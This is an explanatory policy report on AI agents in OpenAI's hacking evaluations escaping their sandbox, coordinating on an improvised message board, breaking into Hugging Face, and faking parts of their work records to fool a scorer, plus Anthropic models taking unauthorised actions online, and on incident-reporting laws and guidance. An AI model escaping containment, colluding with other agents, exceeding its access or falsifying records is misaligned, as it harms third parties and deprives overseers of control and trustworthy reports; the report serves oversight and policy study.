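OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that restrict what a model can do and often keep it off the internet. OpenAI also intends most of them to keep agents apart from one another. According to the company's technical report of 26 August, on 8 May an agent that needed the internet to finish a training task tried and failed to get around the restriction. On 12 May another agent used a shared internal service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

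The table shows how knowledge of the agents' activity spread.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff knew | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use the message board and go online without permission | No announcement |
| 27 June | Staff had traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board, and advised that it need not stop | No announcement |
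| 5–7 July | Staff had found that agents controlled the internal service. They repaired it, and hacking evaluations resumed | OpenAI told the software's maker about a flaw |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not detected the attack | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off the agents |
| 16–17 July | Staff had learned of the break-in and asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
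| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The investigation was still under way | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | Staff had reconstructed events back to 8 May | OpenAI and two outside organisations published reports |

Two groups of employees had seen the message board before the repair in July, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know at the time that it existed or why communication between agents mattered. As in the Pennsylvania gene-therapy trial, people inside the organisation saw warning signs, but the next step went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response", while the company's technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

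### The attack and the link to OpenAI

The evaluation behind the attack was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure what they could do. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

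Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July they rebuilt the message board and reached the internet again. They then found Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, obtained limited internal data and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

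METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part.

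The link to OpenAI is unusually well documented. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the same account in its own investigation. OpenAI also had records of the agents' actions. Unlike the genetic evidence in the Florida dentist case, this evidence did not require statistics or a choice of controls.

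On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted that its models were responsible. A week later it added that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI did not describe the message board until a talk at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* repeats that statement without naming the authorities.

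### What the outside investigators could examine

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

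OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigators mostly studied one week. They did not cover the signs in May, or the days up to 19 July when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to examine:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
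- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security breach had gone;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its response.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the report was good but barely touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation. OpenAI's own account is therefore almost the only evidence of what its staff knew and when. It is also almost the only evidence for the company's claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim may well be correct, but OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood.

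Even within the 18 days, the investigators depended on OpenAI for access. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they had to ask for data instead of searching the company's systems. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. A larger set, provided later, led them to revise their report substantially. They believe this larger set covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

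The three investigators could not read all this material in six days, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents often made poor judgements. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important beyond what they mention in the text. METR admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected its drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

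### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, lists four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury".
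2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around the controls or monitoring that its developer has put in place. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

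A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack, which rules out the kinds of critical safety incident that involve stolen weights or loss of control. The known damage is also far below $1 billion, so the only remaining kind is deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, test the attack against each part of that definition and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also point out that the New York and Illinois laws define critical safety incidents the same way as California's. Any gap in California's definition therefore exists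 in all three laws.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators' August report provided much of the missing evidence.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any code obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in its July announcement that they were after the answers. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied also showed a clear interest in finding ways to falsify their records, and about 7 per cent managed to fake part of one.

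The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned a certain word, but the record showed a different word. METR could not rule out having missed subtler fakes. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter a record, they wrote about fooling the scorer, not people.

This was arguably deception of the developer. OpenAI uses test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so an agent that fakes a pass misleads the company about its own product. Human investigators also later had to rely on the altered records.

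But the law requires deception that subverts the developer's "controls or monitoring", and a scorer only marks a test. It does not restrain an agent or watch for misconduct. The fakes also achieved nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its code. Agents got past the actual controls mostly by breaking through them, which is not deception. Some agents did use forged credentials on OpenAI's systems, which is closer to deception, but they fooled a computer rather than a person.

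A court could probably rule either way. The evidence of deception is stronger than Arnold and Llerena could have known in July, and OpenAI would have found much of it in its own records before anyone outside the company did.

### Whether the evaluation exception applied

The law's exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, so KQED overstated it in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. If OpenAI had built a test to see whether models would falsify their records, falsified records in that test would not count. The evaluation it was running, ExploitGym, tested whether agents could break into specified software. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception, because the evaluation was not designed to produce deception or an attack on a real company.

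The agents that set up the first message board and went online in May were in training runs rather than evaluations, so OpenAI could not have relied on the evaluation exception for those events. The events are weaker evidence of deception, though, since leaving a note where other agents will find it does not by itself mislead anyone.

The incident is not exempt from reporting just because OpenAI had not released the research model. Cal OES must ask on its reporting form whether an incident involved a model's internal use, which would be pointless if the law covered only released models.

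### Whether the attack showed a greater catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so they consider it far from an event that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. They add that better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but that most other improvements in what models can do also make them more dangerous.

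The agents' conduct fits the law better than the scale of the harm does. The definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. The word "demonstrates" in the deception category also suggests that evidence of a higher risk is enough. If that category required harm close to $1 billion, it would add little to the category for catastrophic harm.

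OpenAI's statements support a broad reading. On 26 August it called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control. After saying this publicly, OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a regulator that the incident showed no material increase in risk.

However, OpenAI found that agents in the same evaluation were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models. The attack may therefore be weak evidence of the danger from a released model. But the law counts risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it, and internal tests without the usual safeguards are part of that risk.

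The law also does not specify how large an increase is material. Suppose a model's new ability raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A regulator could call that tenfold increase material, while the developer could answer that the risk is still tiny. Without a baseline, neither could prove the other wrong.

The outside investigators might have narrowed this disagreement, but one of the questions they agreed not to examine was whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. That is close to what a lawyer would need to know. They did find that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined it. But OpenAI describes other agents that left the group, and some that acted to stop the transfer of private data.

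A company has to report only if all three requirements are met, which makes it easier to decide against reporting. In an invented example, a company's lawyer estimates a 50 per cent chance that a court would find deception, an 80 per cent chance that the evaluation exception doesn't apply, and a 30 per cent chance that a court would find a materially increased risk. If the three are independent, the chance that the company had to report is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. They are probably not fully independent, since a model falsifying its records is evidence of both deception and danger. The lawyer could still honestly advise that no report is due, even though two of the three requirements are at least as likely as not to be met.

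### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told two Assembly committees at a 10 August hearing on AI and cybersecurity that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local quotes no reasoning from him on the deception category. He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of falsified records, so his conclusion may have been reasonable given what the public knew at the time.

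Legislators may not have known which question to ask him. The hearing's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), describes the law as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper leaves out the law's deception category, the only one that could have applied.

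A Cal OES spokesperson defended the outcome by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, and the limit is sensible, because the state would learn nothing about a company's models from a report that a criminal had tricked an employee into revealing a password. But in this case the models carried out the attack, and the state could have learned a great deal about them from a report. A better defence is the wording of the law, which the agency did not write and cannot amend.

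A report would have added little to what OpenAI published voluntarily. The law requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July already contained more than that. Reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES releases only combined, anonymous information once a year.

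The threshold matters more when a company says nothing publicly. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own past hacking evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. California therefore has no reliable way to learn how many similar cases other developers have had. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

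Cal OES might still learn about such incidents in other ways. Its reporting portal's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, says members of the public can submit reports too, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. The law requires the agency to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's optional. Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer might mention an attack like this one in a summary, but only if it thinks the attack affects its assessment.

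Other American laws left much the same gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no general rule requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Securities rules apply to public companies when an incident matters to investors. State privacy laws require notice when certain personal information leaks, so Hugging Face would have had to give notice if the agents had taken such data from it. Neither kind of rule is designed to ensure that the government learns when a model has escaped its developer's control.

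### How legislators narrowed the bill in 2025

The bill was broader before September 2025. To meet opponents' objections, legislators limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't specify which kinds they changed, but the most likely are stolen weights and loss of control, which now count only if they result in death or injury.

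If loss of control had been reportable without an injury, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the July attack fell outside the law. The signs in May might also have counted. A report on the agents that went online by 26 May would then have been due around 10 June under the law's 15-day limit, a month before the attack. But the team that saw the agents would have had to recognise a loss of control and tell the people who file reports, which seems doubtful given how little of what the team knew reached the company's leaders.

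The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of developers' risk assessments for internally used models with the confidential summaries to Cal OES. This last change matters most here because the attack came from a model that OpenAI used only internally.

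Legislators had some reason to narrow the bill. An injury is fairly easy to recognise, while people can disagree about what "loss of control" means. In 2025 the evidence that models evade human oversight came mostly from experiments, and the committee's analysis noted that experts disagreed about the danger. But if a report is required only after a death or injury, the state gets its first report after somebody has been hurt. By then, as Arnold and Llerena observe, the government and the public would probably know about the incident anyway.

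### Whether the vetoed bill would have covered the attack

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the bill offered several ways to trigger a report.

The text of SB 1047 largely supports him. It required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general, and defined this as an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways: a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, the theft or escape of model weights, or unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm. The attack fits the first two well, and neither requires an injury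 or proof of deception. The definition also had no exception for evaluations.

But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which in SB 1047 meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably grave. This argument is much like the one over catastrophic risk in SB 53, but OpenAI would have had one doubtful requirement to rely on instead of three. In the invented example, if the lawyer judged that requirement the same way, the chance that the company had to report would rise from 12 to 30 per cent. Wiener's claim is plausible, but he states it more confidently than the bill's wording justifies.

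SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, Newsom objected to this focus on the largest and most expensive models and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. The July attack is a poor example of that danger, because the research model behind it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and so probably met the threshold. His objection may become stronger, since OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

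The bill would also have required annual outside audits. Auditors could have examined OpenAI's safeguards without an invitation, but with only one audit a year, they might easily have missed a message board that agents started in May and used to attack another company in July.

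## Reporting, testing and disclosure rules for frontier AI since the incident

As of December 2026, the only laws that require AI developers to report incidents were written before the Hugging Face attack. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused and changed some of their tests, the US government has issued a demand and voluntary advice, and Australia has promised new rules. Developers have also disclosed further incidents, several of which had gone unnoticed or unreported for months.

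### What the laws require

According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials judged that the Hugging Face attack fell below their reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified EU authorities about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

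The Act's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

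OpenAI has signed the code. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so under the five-day limit it had until 25 July to report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Serious incident: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
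| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
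| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |

The public learns little from reports made under these laws. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and the EU treats them as confidential. GovAI criticises the EU rules for not requiring independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. A company could therefore comply fully and its competitors could still repeat its mistake.

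The EU definition fit the Hugging Face attack better than California's, since the code explicitly mentions cyberattacks and nobody has to prove deception. But the Act still requires serious harm. The State Department processed none of the visa applications from an Anthropic model, and a spam filter caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report either incident to the EU.

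New York gives developers much less time than California. Its law applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, even if the company has its headquarters elsewhere. According to the National Law Review, the state has opened an online portal for developers, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI rules.

The law also requires developers to publish a basic transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. The safety frameworks that large developers publish must cover subjects including outside evaluation and incident response. Large developers must also send summaries to the state of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Under current guidance, these summaries are due every quarter.

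New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so its shorter time limit would not have changed whether the July attack was reportable. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, says Illinois uses the same definition and will also require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028. Connecticut has focused instead on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers. Such a channel might have helped the OpenAI employees who saw the agents' message board before the attack. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports and independent audits, but none has passed.

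Australia may go further, though none of its proposals is law yet. The government's plan of 10 November would require frontier AI companies to report incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes the parliamentary committee's final report, which came after the plan and made 46 recommendations. The committee wants clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. It also recommends that regulators be barred from using a company's compulsory reports of possible unauthorised activity to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence.

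### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on actions its models had taken without permission, some of them on government websites. The company had already briefed the White House. The Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding immediate disclosure, and Hoefer reports that it also told developers to move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated".

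The demand probably created no legal duty, although it sounds like an order. The CNA news service describes the task force as a group of advisers, and advisers cannot usually make binding rules by issuing a statement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. A developer that ignored the demand would still have to obey the state laws and any other rules that applied to it. It might also lose government goodwill, which matters to a company that sells to federal agencies or wants a say in future regulation.

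The demand is also hard to apply. "Immediately" might mean within hours of an agent's action, within hours of somebody noticing it, or as soon as the company understands what happened, and these moments can be months apart.

The task force adopted its charter at the October meeting, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is designing the reporting system, which should cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The president's science advisers will also write a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The deadline applies to the task force, not to developers, and does not guarantee a binding rule.

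At a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage companies hit by AI-powered cyberattacks to report them without fear of legal consequences. According to CNA's report of the official statement, this relief was for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, not AI developers. Michael's progress on national reporting standards for AI developers was a separate item.

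Victims have their own reasons to stay silent. For example, a power company that reports a break-in may reveal that it neglected its security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects businesses that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026.

GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours for developers to encourage candid and early reports, and the Australian committee's proposal would have a similar effect. Both would give a company that reports its own agents some of the protection that pilots already have.

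Separately, the White House is trying to put into practice an accord that it signed with six AI companies in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

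- **By 31 December 2026.** Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027.** Each company is to have minimum standards for these controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

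These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But none of them is a deadline for reporting an incident, and an auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that hired it under a voluntary agreement.

### The definitions of control incident and near miss

The day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed federal advice so far, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST writes technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect the country's computer networks. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order required agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The advice therefore covers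 today's AI agents, not only models smarter than people.

CISA said the ten voluntary practices mainly cover unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk systems that are not public. OpenAI's agents fitted this description in July.

The agencies define a control incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises an operator's limits or oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The operator's limits can be implicit or explicit.

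A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

California's definition depends mostly on injury, huge damage or deception, none of which the federal definition requires. The agencies also include events that don't involve hacking, such as an agent moving money or operating machinery without authorisation. The table applies both definitions to events from 2026.

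| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Control incident or near miss under the federal advice? |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent tried and failed to get around an internet restriction (8 May) | Probably not | Probably a near miss |
| OpenAI agents began leaving notes for each other on a shared service (12 May) | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face (July) | No, according to Cal OES | Control incident |
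| An Anthropic model submitted real visa applications (May and August) | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police (July) | Probably not | Debatable |

The federal definition would therefore have covered warning signs two months before the attack, though OpenAI would have been free not to report them.

The false tip is a debatable case because the model may not have broken any explicit instruction. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not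 submitting a form. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

An operator who prohibits logging in presumably also doesn't want false evidence sent to the police, so the tip could count as breaking an implicit policy. It's less clear whether the tip was "significant", because the spam filter kept it from investigators. In another test, the same model was explicitly told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. That looks like a mistake, but the definition doesn't exempt mistakes.

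The agencies leave a common severity scale for future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria until then. Two companies could therefore classify the same event differently, so a combined count of their reports would mean little.

The advice has also drawn criticism for excluding attackers. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records on its own, this is a control incident. If it does so because it obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page (prompt injection), the advice treats the deletion as instructed, even though the customer loses the same records. A security executive argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this overlooks the companies that agents harm.

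The distinction is still useful to a developer, who would fix the two problems differently. But a victim usually can't tell which one occurred, so a reporting system for victims should accept reports of both.

### Whom the agencies advise telling

The last three practices cover reporting. The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe the steps:

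- **Affected parties.** The developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to another target. It should also share timelines and transcripts with their security staff.
- **Government.** The developer should first make any reports that the law requires, such as those to CISA or law enforcement. It should then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, and explain what the agent did without permission and why.
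- **The public.** Where appropriate, the developer should share details as early as feasible.

The advice on affected parties would have covered Hugging Face and the accounts on four other services that OpenAI's agents entered in July. The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents to a developer. Such a channel would have been of limited use to Hugging Face at first, because the company could not tell whose agents had attacked it. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would make the channel much more useful.

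Public disclosure can conflict with the wishes of those affected. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It therefore describes each case in less detail. Withholding details is reasonable until the organisation has fixed the weakness, but after that, other website owners could learn from the full account.

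Lawsuits are another obstacle. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor might learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. They suggest conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which can keep the findings confidential in court. A company that does this too readily may investigate thoroughly but be reluctant to disclose what it finds.

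NIST's plans for continuing this work include updating its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and studying how organisations can share information about AI incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). For now, the agencies have given developers a common vocabulary and places to send reports, but reporting remains voluntary.

### Paused tests and the conditions for restarting them

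Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins from the company's past evaluations and encouraged other laboratories to review theirs. No authority had ordered the review that found the break-ins. Anthropic carried it out in response to OpenAI's announcement.

Anthropic then paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also briefly paused some training and its own tests of unreleased models.

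OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August, and in September it paused training of its latest models again. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which left the decision to OpenAI. In 2019, by contrast, the FDA halted stool-transplant trials until the investigators showed the agency that they were screening the stool properly.

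The October practices contain a more specific set of conditions, though here too the company's own senior leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before restarting an agent after an incident, a developer should:

- rebuild the system from versions it has verified;
- repair or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited;
- check that the monitoring, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work;
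- confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did;
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

The replay is probably the most informative of these checks, because it can fail. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system would have caught the July attack is this kind of result. But the system may miss an agent that takes a different route, so a successful replay is only a minimum requirement.

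The agencies also warn about a problem peculiar to AI training. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn either to follow the rule or to break it without being detected. The agencies therefore recommend recovery methods that do not make future misconduct harder to detect. This matters for Anthropic, which describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). If the number of detected cases then falls, Anthropic will have to check that the model hasn't become better at hiding them.

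Anthropic has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. A working cutoff would have prevented the visa applications regardless of the model's behavior. But it would not protect people from agents that employees use in ordinary work. In one of Anthropic's cases, a company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 when the model obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query data that normally required a fee.

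Cutting off internet access also makes tests less realistic, since many customers will use the model online. The cutoff can fail, too. OpenAI's agents twice reached the internet from environments that were supposed to prevent this.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can reduce these risks or add to them. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company after mistaking it for a fictional one has made a different error from a model that attacks a company it has identified as real. Either way, the models broke into real companies, which better coordination between Anthropic and its partner might have prevented.

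But an outside inquiry also helped uncover a case that Anthropic had missed. In its first review, the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it believed the models had internet access. SecurityWeek reports that it overlooked a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was investigating the three incidents, and found a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's system in January.

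This look-back investigation had a great advantage over most of those in medicine, because the transcripts recorded what the models had done and nobody had to persuade patients to take a test. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, if each incident took up one transcript. We can infer little from this rate about other companies, or even about Anthropic's later tests, because it depends on how many machines somebody had connected to the internet by mistake. The missing batch also shows that even good records are useful only if investigators find all of them.

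METR had no legal power to demand this material. The October practices and the White House accord both encourage outside auditing, but neither stops a company from withdrawing an auditor's access. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and Australia's plan would make independent evaluation compulsory.

### How long the later incidents took to come to light

The time between an agent's action and the first warning to those affected consists of the time the developer takes to detect the action and the time it then takes to notify somebody. Public accounts often give only the total or only one of these times.

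| Incident | When it happened | Delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Until Anthropic detected it |
| Breach by Google's Gemini | May | About 4 months | Until Google confirmed it |
| First visa applications | May | At least 131 days | Until Anthropic's public report |
| Last visa applications | August | At least 39 days | Until Anthropic's public report |
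| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | June | 84 days | Until OpenAI notified Australia |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 72 days | Until Anthropic detected it |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 81 days | Until Anthropic notified the police |

The figures for Gemini and the Medicare portal come from TechRadar's article by a security company executive, and the Gemini figure is rough. Google may have known about the breach for some time before confirming it. Anthropic told the agencies about the visa applications before it published its report.

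The false tip is the clearest case because the police published all the dates. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, stopped the automated test that had produced it and added another check to future tests. It notified the police on 7 October and met them the next day.

Detection took 72 of the 81 days. If Anthropic had been required to notify the police within 72 hours of discovering the tip, the police would have heard by 1 October instead of 7 October, while a 15-day limit would not have made the notice any earlier. Daily checks of what the model was submitting could have saved far more time than either deadline.

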